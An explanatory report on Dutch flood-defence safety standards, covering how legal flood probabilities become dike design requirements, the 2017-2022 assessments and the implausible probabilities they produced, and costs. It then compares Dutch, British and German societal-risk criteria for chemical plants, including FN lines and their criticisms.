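| If the cost-benefit analysis decides | One class less strict than the alert value | Median probability for 2050 |
| Main classes | 1 in 100 to 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 |
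| Use in design | The dike must still meet it at the end of its planned life | None directly |

The classes run 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The government rounded to them because a separate figure for every segment would have suggested more precision than the calculations had. As a result, about one segment in ten has the same lower limit and alert value. In the worked example, the limit on individual risk gave a flood probability of 1 in 650 and the corresponding alert value is 1 in 1,300, so both round to 1 in 1,000. An alert value equal to the lower limit gives no early warning, so for such segments the subsidy becomes available once the flood probability exceeds the next stricter class, here 1 in 3,000.

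The first version of the bill listed only the alert values for most segments, and managers had to multiply these by three to get the lower limits. The Raad van State (2016), the council that advises the government on legislation, objected that the lower limit was the actual guarantee of safety, so the law should state it for each segment. The calculated ratio of the lower limit to the alert value varied from one to five, so a standard factor of three could make some lower limits too lenient. Delft University of Technology had called the arrangement a design flaw that would cause confusion. The government accepted the advice and put the alert values and the lower limits in separate annexes.

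Figures in Dutch documents can still be confusing, because many authors write "the standard" without saying whether they mean the alert value or the lower limit. The numbers that the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, proposed in 2014 were alert values. Kind's optimal flood probabilities, such as 1 in 13,700 near Rotterdam, were median probabilities and should also be compared with alert values. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection gives lower limits of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000 for the segments of Central Holland. A segment with an alert value of 1 in 3,000 usually has a lower limit of 1 in 1,000, so mixing them up causes an error of a factor of three.

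The Water Act became part of the Environment Act on 1 January 2024, according to the Delta Programme. The lower limit is now called an "environmental value" and the alert value a "signalling parameter", but the numbers carried over from the 2017 law (Staatscourant, 2022).

### From a segment to a design requirement

Before an engineer can use a flood probability for 15 kilometres of dike to design a clay layer or a slope, someone has to divide that probability among the ways the dike can fail and then allow for the dike's length.

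The first division is called a *failure probability budget*. The rules for the 2017 assessment included a standard budget, applied here to a segment with a lower limit of 1 in 1,000 a year:

| Cause of failure | Share | Permitted yearly probability for the whole segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water flowing or splashing over the dike | 24% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Seepage that carries away sand (piping) | 24% | 1 in 4,200 |
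| Damage to the outer covering, followed by erosion | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sliding of a slope | 4% | 1 in 25,000 |
| A lock or other structure that fails to close | 4% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Piping at a structure | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Collapse of a structure | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Other causes | 30% | 1 in 3,300 |

The shares add up to 100%. If every cause stays within its allowance, the segment's flood probability stays within the limit. It is usually somewhat below the limit, because several kinds of failure can coincide. The standard budget for dunes is 70% for erosion by waves and 30% for everything else.

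Managers can choose other shares. If the soil makes it expensive to prevent slopes from sliding, a manager can allow more than 4% for sliding and make the dike stronger against other threats. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, halving or doubling a share hardly changes the dimensions of the dike, so a share of 24% is in practice much the same as one of 10% or 50%. The choice matters more for small shares, such as the one for sliding, because they can be increased many times over.

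The second division allows for the *length effect*, the greater chance of a weak spot in a longer dike. The effect is larger for failures caused by weak soil than for those caused by insufficient height, because a dike that is high enough at one point is probably high enough at the next, while firm soil at one point gives little assurance about the ground further along.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the soil under the segment behaves like ten independent stretches. The allowance for piping was 24% of 1 in 1,000, or 0.00024 a year. Each stretch can then have a probability of only

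0.00024 / 10 = 0.000024 a year, or about 1 in 42,000.

For sliding, the same calculation gives 1 in 250,000. For overtopping, the requirement stays at 1 in 4,200 if length makes no difference. A legal limit of 1 in 1,000 can become a requirement 250 times stricter for one cause of failure at one place. The order of the two steps matters because an engineer cannot allow for length before knowing which cause of failure the requirement concerns.

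Engineers can now calculate the failure probability of a cross-section and compare it with the requirement. More often they use *partial safety factors*, which turn the requirement into an ordinary design check. The engineer takes a cautious estimate of the soil's strength, such as a value that the real strength has a 95% chance of exceeding, and divides it by a factor. If the estimate is 24 kilopascals and the factor is 1.2, the check uses a strength of 20 kilopascals. The engineer also multiplies a cautious estimate of the load by its own factor. The design passes if the reduced strength exceeds the increased load.

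The safety factors resemble the fixed margins in older design rules, but Schweckendiek and Slomp explain that specialists calibrated them so that a dike that passes should also meet the required failure probability. Because the factors have to work at many different sites, they are sometimes stricter than necessary, and a full probability calculation can then save money. In 2016 such calculations were possible for only a few causes of failure, and some old rules remained in use. One, a 1910 rule for piping, was based on failures of brick dams in India and had no explicit link to a failure probability.

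An engineer who uses partial safety factors still checks a design against given values, much as under the old law, but those values can now be traced back to the risk they are supposed to achieve. Later rules leave more to the manager. IPLO's *Draaiboek LBO-2*, the guide to the second national assessment, puts more weight on understanding how a particular dike behaves and treats models as support.

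### Why the old and new numbers are not comparable

Central Holland's old standard of 1 in 10,000 a year was an exceedance probability, while its new lower limits, which run from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000 a year, are flood probabilities. The difference in numbers therefore does not by itself mean that the government relaxed the standard for some dikes and tightened it for others.

Under the old rules, engineers generally designed dikes to withstand water at the design level without even minor damage, such as a loosened outer covering. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection estimates that this extra strength gave Central Holland a flood probability below 1 in 10,000 and possibly close to 1 in 100,000.

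The standards also apply to different lengths of dike. One kilometre of dike with a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 can be much weaker than ten kilometres with the same total probability. If the government split a segment into three equal parts and gave each a limit of 1 in 3,000, the published standard would look three times stricter, but the dikes would need roughly the same dimensions. The government therefore tried to keep segments similar in length, although they still range from 0.2 to 47 kilometres.

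A meaningful comparison of the old and new rules has to be based on the dikes they would require at the same place. On that basis, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection judges the new requirements stricter for almost all dike segments, mainly because they include the length effect. For dunes and for structures such as locks, where the old rules already resembled limits on failure probability, it finds the new requirements equally strict or slightly less strict.

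## Proving that a dike meets its probability: Dutch experience since 2017

Since 2017, the managers of Dutch flood defences have had to show whether the flood probability of each segment stays within its legal limits. They must report to the minister at least once every twelve years. The first round ended in December 2022 and covered 237 segments totalling about 3,500 kilometres. Managers had to learn the methods and software during the round, because both had become available only in 2017.

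To assess a segment, the manager divides it into sections of roughly uniform soil and shape, then looks at each cause of failure in each section. *Naar geloofwaardige overstromingskansen* (2020), ENW's advisory report on the new method, describes the steps. The manager first uses a simple test to rule out causes of failure with a negligible probability, then runs a detailed test with standard models for the rest. If these models do not suit the place, or their result is not believable, the rules require a custom test, which can be anything from the manager's reasoned judgement to an advanced computer model. Software then allows for the length effect and combines all the results into one probability for the segment.

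The manager compares this probability with the alert value and the lower limit and puts the segment in one of five categories. Pol (2024), in *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1*, places the boundary between C and D at 30 times the lower limit. For a segment with an alert value of 1 in 3,000 and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000, the categories work out as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Yearly flood probability in this example | Share of all segments in 2022 |
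| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | Easily meets the alert value | Far below 1 in 3,000 | 3% |
| A | Meets the alert value | Below 1 in 3,000 | 25% |
| B | Meets only the lower limit | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| C | Fails the lower limit | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 33 | 36% |
| D | Fails the lower limit by a wide margin | Above 1 in 33 | 26% |

The shares come from *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) by ILT, the Dutch transport and environment inspectorate. ILT checks that each manager has followed the rules and then issues a declaration of conformity, which the manager needs to get money from the national programme to strengthen a dike. Managers who ran out of time could give a provisional verdict if they could show that the segment was not in D, and they did so for 49 segments.

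### Why most segments failed

In total, 62% of the segments did not meet the lower limit. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2023), which is responsible for flood protection, said it had expected many to fail. Managers have until 2050 to meet the standards. Most of the segments that managers had recently strengthened fell into A or B, and nearly all the dunes on the North Sea coast passed.

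Most segments along the Maas in North Brabant and Gelderland were in category D. An earlier programme, Room for the River, had widened rivers to lower water levels, which mainly helped dikes that were too low. The new assessments showed that many river dikes were also too weak.

The percentages also overstate the length of dike that is deficient, because one weak stretch or one lock can make a whole segment fail the assessment. A 26-kilometre dike between Medemblik and Enkhuizen, on the IJsselmeer, failed because of unstable slopes, but only 3% of that length contributed substantially to the calculated probability.

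Because the deadline is 2050, a dike could fail without its manager having missed any legal date, but the deadline does not explain the size of some of the calculated probabilities.

### Dikes that should have failed long ago

In 2019 the inspectorate was already asking how a dike could have a flood probability above 1 in 10 a year if nobody had ever seen a serious problem there. Pol, an engineer at the consultancy HKV, and specialists from the water authorities later examined ten such segments for the Expertise Network for Flood Protection. Four of the segments had a calculated flood probability of about 1 a year, which would mean a flood almost every year, although no primary flood defence in the country had breached for decades.

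Even a probability of 1 in 5 is hard to reconcile with experience. If every year were an independent trial, such a dike would have a chance of

0.8²⁰ = 0.0115, or about 1 in 87,

of surviving for twenty years. The years are not really independent, because much of the uncertainty concerns soil that stays the same, but for that very reason each high water the dike survives should lower the estimate.

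Five of Pol's ten cases show how much the evidence varied:

| Segment | Lower limit | Calculated flood probability | Main cause | What managers had seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delfland river dike | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | Underwater slope sliding away | No such slide for years |
| Moerdijk–Oosterhout | 1 in 300 | About 1 | Piping | Frequent sand-carrying springs, sagging slope |
| Medemblik–Enkhuizen | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 | Sliding of the inner slope | Cracks, even in ordinary conditions |
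| Hoeksche Waard, south | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | Piping | No sand-carrying springs |
| Keent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 | Piping | Seepage, an isolated sand-carrying spring |

The southern dike of the Hoeksche Waard, an island south of Rotterdam, is the clearest case of an exaggerated failure probability. In 1954, before the Delta Works sheltered the area, the dike held back water at 3.82 metres above NAP. Water that high now has a yearly chance of about 1 in 500,000. The assessment nevertheless gave the segment a yearly failure probability of 1 in 5, and it stayed out of category D only because its limit is lenient.

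At Drimmelen, in the Moerdijk–Oosterhout segment, the danger was real. A change in 2016 had connected one stretch of dike directly to the outside water, and since then it had faced no water level higher than one that occurs every two or three years. Its long history therefore gave little assurance that it was safe, and the manager strengthened it urgently. Excluding that stretch, the segment's piping probability was about 1 in 30.

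Managers often wrote in their reports that they did not recognise the calculated probability but did recognise the category and the weak places. Pol looked only at very large probabilities, where a dike's survival shows that something is wrong with the calculation. An error would be much harder to spot if the calculated probability were 1 in 5,000 and the true one 1 in 500, and some causes of failure, such as burrowing beavers, had no calculated probability. His findings therefore do not show that Dutch dikes in general are safer than calculated.

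### Where the large numbers came from

One of the main causes was that managers only needed a stable category, so they could stop refining the calculation once they could argue that more work would not change the category. If the lower limit is 1 in 3,000, any probability above 1 in 100 is in category D. Between Westervoort and Doesburg, on the river IJssel, the calculation gave 1 in 8, and the manager reported "more than 1 in 100". Analysts generally start from cautious assumptions and relax them as they learn more, so a calculation that stops early tends to give too high a probability.

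Much of the caution came from rules of thumb built into the standard method. Default soil values had to be safe across a wide range of places. The piping software assumed a 10% uncertainty in the length of the water's path under the dike, even where that path was little longer than the dike's width, which engineers know quite accurately. The detailed test also treated a slide or a damaged grass cover as failure, although the rest of the dike might still hold back the water, and it did not account for emergency repairs.

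ENW pointed out in 2020 that such caution hardly matters if the dike passes the assessment anyway. It matters a great deal when a dike fails the assessment, because the manager then needs to know how urgent the work is and how much of the dike to rebuild. Engineers also use largely the same models for design, so overestimated failure probabilities can lead to oversized dikes.

The segment near Medemblik would have been in category D even without allowing for length. Its weakest cross-section had a calculated probability of 1 in 28, which was already enough for that category. Allowing for length and adding up the sections raised the probability to 1 in 6 for the surrounding section and 1 in 3 for the whole segment, nine times the figure for the cross-section.

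The Delfland dike shows what can happen when a model is used outside the range it was made for. A formula based on slides in Zeeland gave the dike's weakest underwater slopes a 70% chance of sliding each year. The dike's slopes were steeper than those the formula could properly correct for, and stone covered only part of them. Without the risk of underwater sliding, the segment would have been in category A. Experts could not dismiss that risk, because the shipping channel beside the dike is 20 metres deep, but a 70% yearly chance did not fit slopes that had stayed in place for years.

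Many of the ten segments had passed the previous national test on the same causes of failure that now produced very high probabilities of failure. The reason must be the new models or how people used them, because the stricter legal limits play no part in calculating how likely a dike is to fail. At Keent, on the Maas, the manager had widened the dike about ten years earlier to protect it against piping, following Bligh's old rule, but the new model put its probability of failure from piping at 1 in 8.

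The way assessments were funded, bought and inspected discouraged managers from correcting such results. Managers paid for assessments themselves, but could get a subsidy for soil investigations once a strengthening project had started. They could also buy a simple or detailed test at a fixed price, but this is difficult for a custom test, which is open-ended. The inspectorate checked whether they had followed the prescribed steps, but not whether the outcome was plausible. As a result, many corrections came late. Of 14 strengthening projects that ENW cites, only three kept their original scope. Changes to the others ranged from a 92% reduction to a 56% increase.

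ENW was confident in 2020 that engineers could produce credible probabilities with existing knowledge, but several managers in Pol's cases still got an unrealistic probability after intensive soil research, custom tests and expert sessions. This suggests that the models themselves are part of the problem.

### Making the probabilities believable

One remedy is to analyse the whole *failure path*, the events from the first damage to a flood. Suppose a slope has a 1 in 20 chance of sliding in a year, and the remaining dike then has a 1 in 10 chance of giving way before anyone can repair it. The probability of a flood that year is 1 in 200. At Keent, an analysis of how much dike would remain after a slide reduced the estimated probability for the weakest section by a factor of 250. This would lower the segment's estimated probability of failure by sliding from 1 in 20 to 1 in 140.

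Another is *proven strength*, which means revising the estimate of a dike's strength based on the high water it has survived. None of the ten assessments had included this in the calculated probability, because managers found it difficult and time-consuming. In the Hoeksche Waard, the manager made a rough trial calculation, assigning every cross-section a probability of 1 in 4,000 because the dike had survived seventy years of loads. This lowered the segment's piping probability from 1 in 6 to 1 in 140. The argument weakens if conditions have changed, as they had at Drimmelen, or if the dike has visibly moved under past loads, as it had near Medemblik.

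Better measurements can also help, but they show how sensitive the results are. Between Moerdijk and Willemstad, the manager tested the effect of counting all the land between the dike and the water in the piping model. This land can force seepage to take a longer route, and counting it made the calculated probability 3 to 100,000 times smaller.

ENW also recommended checking plausibility from the start. The manager and outside reviewers would discuss the dike's history and weak places before using any software. They would then try the model at a few locations and investigate any result that contradicted experience. To make time for this, managers would stop analysing every cause of failure in every section and concentrate on the causes and sections likely to determine the result of the assessment.

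Guidance for the second round, which runs from 2023 to 2034, makes a credible flood probability one of its leading principles. But as ENW's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen* (2024) notes, the sector has not agreed on when a probability is realistic enough, and the new regulation leaves the purpose of the assessment to each manager. Anyone could download the first-round probabilities from a public register, without a warning that many were only good enough to choose a category. Pol worried that insurers and planners might take them for estimates of real risk.

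### The bill

The verdicts also fed into estimates of how much dike the country would have to strengthen by 2050:

| Year of estimate | Length | Cost | Price level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | About 1,500 km | €8.5 to 13.8 billion | 2013 |
| 2023 | Almost 2,000 km | €15.7 to 32.9 billion, average about €24 billion | 2023 |
| 2025 | About 1,400 km | €14 to 23 billion | 2024 |

There was a 30% chance that the cost would fall outside the 2023 range. The national government and the water authorities each pay half the cost of the Flood Protection Programme, which strengthens the dikes. Together they expected to contribute about €12.6 billion from 2023 to 2050.

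*Resultaten evaluatie Waterwet, subsidieregeling HWBP en herijking HWBP* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025) lowered the estimated length to 1,400 kilometres, largely because analysts now allowed for segments in which only part of the dike needs work. ENW considered this the best estimate currently possible. The length was slightly below the 2014 figure, but the cost was much higher. The midpoints of the cost ranges work out to about €7 million per kilometre in 2014 and €13 million in 2025, before correcting for inflation. Even the low end of the 2025 cost range exceeded the roughly €12 billion available.

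By January 2026, after ten years of work, 230 of the programme's 1,400 kilometres of dike met the standard (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). At that rate, 23 kilometres a year, the programme would finish long after 2050. Finishing the remaining 1,170 kilometres by 2050 would require about 49 a year. The government and the water authorities have agreed to add €2.5 billion for the period to 2036.

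### Reviewing the limits themselves

The size of the task also depends on the legal limits. For the first twelve-yearly review, in 2023 and 2024, the research institute Deltares checked the assumptions behind them for the 215 segments that protect land directly. It found no reason to change most of the standards. For 36 segments the government could consider a change, and in January 2026 the minister proposed less strict lower limits for eleven of them:

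| Place | Segment | Present lower limit | Proposed lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schiermonnikoog | 1-1 and 1-2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Ameland | 2-2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Terschelling | 3-1 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Terschelling | 3-2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Vlieland | 4-1 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Texel | 5-1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Texel | 5-2 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
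| Hollandsche IJssel | 15-3 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Waal | 43-5 and 43-6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The first five places are the inhabited Wadden Islands, off the northern coast. The minister postponed a decision on the Maas valley in Limburg. New calculations gave no reason to change at least 22 of its 46 segments. But many of the others protect land where a flood would probably kill nobody, which raised the question of whether they should count as primary defences.

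The limit on individual risk stays the same, but the estimated consequences of a flood have changed. New simulations showed milder floods in some areas. The 2017 standards for the islands assumed that nobody would reach safety in time, whereas experts now expect 50 to 60% of people to do so. If individual risk determines the standard, the new evacuation estimate alone allows a flood probability 2 to 2.5 times higher, since 40 to 50% of people remain exposed instead of all of them. Schiermonnikoog's flood probability limit would become ten times less strict, so the remaining factor of four or five must come from lower estimated mortality and from rounding to the legal classes.

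### The islands' objections

The proposal has little immediate effect on most of the islands, in some cases because managers have just strengthened the dikes. On Schiermonnikoog it would remove most of the reason for a dike project already in preparation. Persbureau Ameland's *Schiermonnikoog vindt luisterend oor bij Deltacommissaris* (2026) reported the municipality's objection that evacuating an island is almost impossible and that people can shelter there only temporarily. Island authorities accepted the national method but wanted a separate standard, and worried about how people would manage in the days after a flood.

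In parliament, Bromet, De Hoop and colleagues (2026) asked whether the government was lowering the standard before finishing the islands' emergency plans, and whether the longer life of the recently strengthened dikes existed only on paper. Vincent Karremans, the minister since early 2026, replied that residents would keep the same basic protection as everyone else and that emergency plans were necessary whatever the standard. He argued that the existing dike on Schiermonnikoog was already safe enough under the new calculation, and that money spent there would be unavailable for dikes that needed it more. A flood on the island might cause tens of millions of euros in direct damage and a few deaths, compared with many billions and hundreds of deaths along the rivers.

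Part of the dispute was about what "evacuation" meant. The islanders meant leaving the island, but in the calculation anyone who reaches ground that stays dry counts as evacuated. On Schiermonnikoog such ground is within walking distance, and most of the village would stay dry even in conditions expected once in 2,000 years. People who go upstairs in a flooded house do not count as evacuated, so the estimate is cautious in that respect. These points answer the objection about deaths during the flood better than the objection about the days that follow, because the formula for individual risk does not cover those days.

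The minister denied any financial motive and said that the review had followed the national method. But in the same answers, the minister repeatedly cited the shortage of money for dikes elsewhere. A revision that follows from new evidence can still look like a budget cut to people who live behind the dike, especially if they learn of it when a planned project is in doubt.

The changes have not become law. They require an amendment to a government decree, which involves public consultation, advice from the Raad van State and scrutiny by both houses of parliament. In April 2026 Karremans expected this to take about a year and a half. In June he and the municipality agreed to spend the following months investigating the island's flood protection, according to Drimble's *Onderzoek naar bescherming Schiermonnikoog tegen overstromingen* (2026). Until the amendment takes effect, the lower limit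 on Schiermonnikoog remains 1 in 1,000 a year.

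## Setting a limit for accidents that kill many people: chemical plants

When a government licenses a chemical plant, it can also decide what others may build nearby. The Dutch limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year, is not enough to guide that decision. Suppose that an accident with a yearly chance of 5 in a million would kill one in ten residents of a nearby district. Individual risk there is

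0.000005 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 a year, or 1 in 2 million,

which meets the limit. If ten people live in the district, the accident kills one of them. If ten thousand live there, it kills a thousand, but the individual risk is still 1 in 2 million.

Making an installation safer can bring more people within reach of an accident. Jongejan describes a 2005 agreement that required the Dutch suppliers of LPG, a liquefied gas used as car fuel, to put a heat-resistant coating on their tanker trucks to make them less likely to explode in a fire. The risk contours around filling stations shrank, and some municipalities could build on more land. New houses there can meet the limit on individual risk, but an explosion could then kill more people.

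British planning had a similar gap. O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* that HSE's advice on a new development considered how many people it would bring, but not how many already lived around the hazardous site. Each new housing estate could therefore pass while the possible death toll from an accident kept growing.

### The accidents of the 1970s

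In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers, and a year later another plant exploded at Beek in the Netherlands. The Dutch company DSM owned the plant at Beek and part of the one at Flixborough. Both explosions did far more damage than experts had expected. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, the Dutch were also arguing about whether to let tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam, and some people imagined explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. The government wanted numbers to make the debate more realistic.

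In Britain, an advisory committee set up after Flixborough recommended estimating both the consequences of chemical releases and their likely frequency. The best-known early study arose from a planning dispute on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where two oil companies had permission to build refineries. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the study to a public inquiry into whether to withdraw one of the permissions. HSE published the results in 1978. A Dutch study of six installations near Rotterdam, known as COVO, followed.

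The COVO estimates of societal risk were high, even after industry had helped to make them realistic. In *Better science does not make decisions easier*, Ale (2014) recalls that industry did not want the results widely known and that they stayed secret for about five years. By then the government had made it compulsory to calculate such risks and publish the results.

A later Dutch study, of LPG use, calculated individual risk, societal risk and the average number of deaths. Dutch chemical policy adopted only the first two. Ale reports that experts already considered an average insufficient for decisions about disasters.

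Analysts also had to choose how to show societal risk on a graph. They first plotted each accident scenario as a separate point, but the graph then depended on how they grouped the accidents. If an analyst splits one scenario with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 into ten similar ones of 1 in 100,000, each point is ten times lower although the plant is the same. An FN curve hardly changes, because it adds the frequencies together. It also helped that, because "governments do not like to be inventors", as Ale put it, there was a precedent: the British nuclear engineer Farmer had used such curves in 1967.

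### The Dutch line and the British point

The Dutch criterion is a line on the FN graph. For accidents that kill N or more people, with N at least 10, it is

F = 0.001/N² a year.

At 10 deaths this gives 0.001/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain has no such line, only HSE's single point of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. The table below compares the two at other death tolls by extending the British point, assuming that the frequency limit falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

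| Deaths, at least | Dutch line, per year | British point, extended | British value divided by Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 (HSE's own figure) | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The invented plant in the first section meets the British limit but exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 275 at 50 deaths and 2,500 at 500 deaths. The district of ten thousand people described above, where there is a 5 in a million chance each year that a thousand people die, would exceed the Dutch line by a factor of 5,000 while meeting the limit on individual risk.

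These ratios exaggerate how much stricter Dutch policy is, because HSE's point marks where risk becomes intolerable, while the Dutch line is closer to a benchmark for an acceptable plant. The ALARP duty still applies below HSE's point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, tells officials to consider both individual risk and the concern an activity causes in society.

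About 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded even the lenient British point when HSE estimated the societal risk around all of them. HSE used reports that operators of the most hazardous sites have had to submit since 1999 on how likely major accidents are and how many people they could harm. O'Donnell wrote in 2009 that Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk and that HSE was testing several methods with local planners.

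HSE did not always conclude that it needed an FN criterion. A study for HSE on large petroleum sites found that strict control of individual risk close to the tanks would make further controls on societal risk unnecessary. The study proposed a 150-metre zone in which HSE would advise against any normally occupied building. A fixed distance can therefore replace an FN criterion for this fairly uniform type of site.

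### What the slope means

FN lines generally have the form

F = C/N^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that falls by α steps for every step to the right. With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls such a line risk neutral, since frequency multiplied by deaths is the same all along it. With the Dutch slope of 2, they may happen only a hundredth as often.

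A slope of 2 therefore gives each death more weight when more people die at once. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj converts this weight into money, counting an accident that kills one person as 7 million Swiss francs. If 100 people die together, each death counts as 700 million francs and the accident as 70 billion. An accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 trillion, more than 7% of the world's yearly output. The conversion is exact only for a plant with one possible accident.

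Large accidents can be weighed more heavily for practical reasons. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and rescue services, so that people die who would have survived a smaller accident, and it can leave a neighbourhood unable to recover. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* accepts these arguments but finds no basis in them for a slope of exactly 2. It suggests that a slope of 1 would be enough for accidents with up to about five deaths, which emergency services can handle, and that the line could be steeper above 500 to 1,000 deaths.

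Evidence about public attitudes is mixed. Jongejan cites psychological studies in which the potential for catastrophe helps to explain how people perceive risks. A literature review for HSE, summarised by O'Donnell, found little evidence that people object to large death tolls as such. They react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that seem to warn of further danger, or for which they can blame a company or government. A second review for HSE found some support for considering the size of accidents in the final decision, but the balance of opinion was against giving it extra weight in the calculation. If the reviews are right, the number of deaths is a rough substitute for several things that the public cares about, and a steep line will sometimes set stricter limits on accidents that the public objects to less.

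Høj would rather estimate the indirect damage of a large accident directly and add it to the deaths. This would show the reasons for extra caution, although someone would still have to put a value on fear and social disruption.

### From a limit to a duty to justify

In its 1989 policy paper, the Dutch government treated the line as a maximum for societal risk. It had first developed the line for LPG filling stations and then applied it to all major hazard sites, including refineries. An attempt to extend it to airports failed because Schiphol, the country's main airport, could have met it only at too high a cost.

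The External Safety Decree of 2004 made the limit on individual risk legally binding, but not the line for societal risk. An authority could approve a plan that exceeded the line if it justified the decision, and it had to give reasons for any increase in societal risk. According to Jongejan, this duty was often the stricter test. Even if a plant's societal risk was far below the line, the municipality had to explain why it wanted to add houses nearby. The Environment Act replaced the decree in 2024.

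The different legal status makes sense if the two criteria serve different purposes. Jongejan sees the individual limit mainly as a way to protect a few people from a disproportionate burden that a majority might otherwise impose on them. The societal criterion is meant to balance the danger of disasters against the cost of preventing them, which varies from place to place. It is also harder to apply plot by plot, because the effect of a new house on societal risk depends on how many other people already live around the plant.

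The weakness of a duty to justify is that the municipality that has to assess a development may also gain from it. A wider safety zone takes up valuable building land, and Jongejan found that both municipalities and plant owners had become reluctant to reduce risk beyond what the law required.

### German distances

German authorities set required distances without estimating how often accidents would happen. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 description of the system, explicit rules defined a reference accident for each kind of installation, specifying what would escape and how. Analysts calculated how far the accident's heat, pressure or poison would be harmful, and this gave the required distance. Two authorities assessing the same installation therefore had little room to disagree.

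The rules left out some accidents larger than the reference ones, such as the collapse of a tank, an explosion when escaping gas ignites late, or a fire that bursts several containers at once. They therefore treated a town just outside the distance the same as an empty field there, although only the town could suffer a disaster. The Danish agency compares planning on reference accidents alone to denying that anything worse can happen, and says it leaves emergency services with no basis for preparing for worse accidents.

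Setting distances also requires judgement about numbers, since someone has to decide how much heat or pressure is harmful. Germany used a heat radiation threshold of 1.6 kilowatts per square metre, compared with 3 in France and Italy, which made German distances longer. But its pressure threshold was 100 millibars, twice the French value for direct injury. The Danish agency suspected that countries either disagreed about what causes harm or treated the types of danger inconsistently.

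The agency proposed keeping the simple distance but linking it to a frequency. The reference accident would be the one with the longest reach among those expected more often than about 1 in 100,000 a year. A given accident typically affects only a tenth or a hundredth of the area within its reach, because the wind blows a cloud in one direction. Individual risk at the boundary would then be about

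1 in 100,000 × 1/10 = 1 in a million a year

or lower, close to the Dutch limit. Authorities would assess rarer accidents separately to see whom they could kill beyond the boundary. France had moved from reference accidents toward a mixed system after an explosion in Toulouse. It sorted accidents into classes of frequency and severity, and its limits were averse to large accidents in much the same way as the Dutch line.

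### Can an FN line give consistent answers?

A regulator using an FN line judges a plant by the one point where the plant's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that this can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. If two plants are each just tolerable, they should also be just tolerable together when judged against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, describe two plants for which this fails. The limit for each plant is F = 1/N, and the frequencies are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. Plant A has one possible accident, which kills 10 people, and plant B has one that kills 100.

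| | At least 10 deaths, per year | At least 100 deaths, per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for one plant | 0.1 | 0.01 | |
| Plant A | 0.1 | 0 | Just meets the limit |
| Plant B | 0.01 | 0.01 | Just meets the limit |
| Limit for both plants | 0.2 | 0.02 | |
| A and B together | 0.11 | 0.01 | Well within the limit |

The pair comes closest to its limit at 10 deaths, where it uses 0.11/0.2, or 55%, of what the limit allows. Neither plant has changed, but their curves touch the line at different numbers of deaths, so each plant is below its own limit where the other reaches it. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each plant would fail on its own, but the pair would still pass, with 0.165 at 10 deaths and 0.015 at 100. The slope of the line does not cause this, because the same thing happens on the Dutch line, which has a different slope. There, a plant that just meets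 the limit at 10 deaths and another that just meets it at 100 would together use 50.5% of their joint limit.

Regulators usually give every site the same line instead of adding limits up, which creates the opposite problem. A company that ran A and B on a single site would fail, with 0.11 against a limit of 0.1, but if it split the site into two companies, both would pass. Jongejan notes that Dutch rules on individual risk at first discouraged such splits, because each new company would have become a neighbour exposed to the other's risk, but the 2004 decree dropped that provision.

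The same difficulty affects roads, where the Dutch applied a line to each kilometre. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre exactly meets the line. On the second, one kilometre has five times the risk the line allows and the others have little risk. The second route fails and the first passes, although the first has almost five times the total risk.

Another objection is that a single point gives little information about the rest of the curve. Høj compares two systems that both just meet a line of slope 1. One has a single possible accident and causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The other follows the line at every number of deaths and causes 0.075, or 7.5 times as many, but the two count as equal under the FN line.

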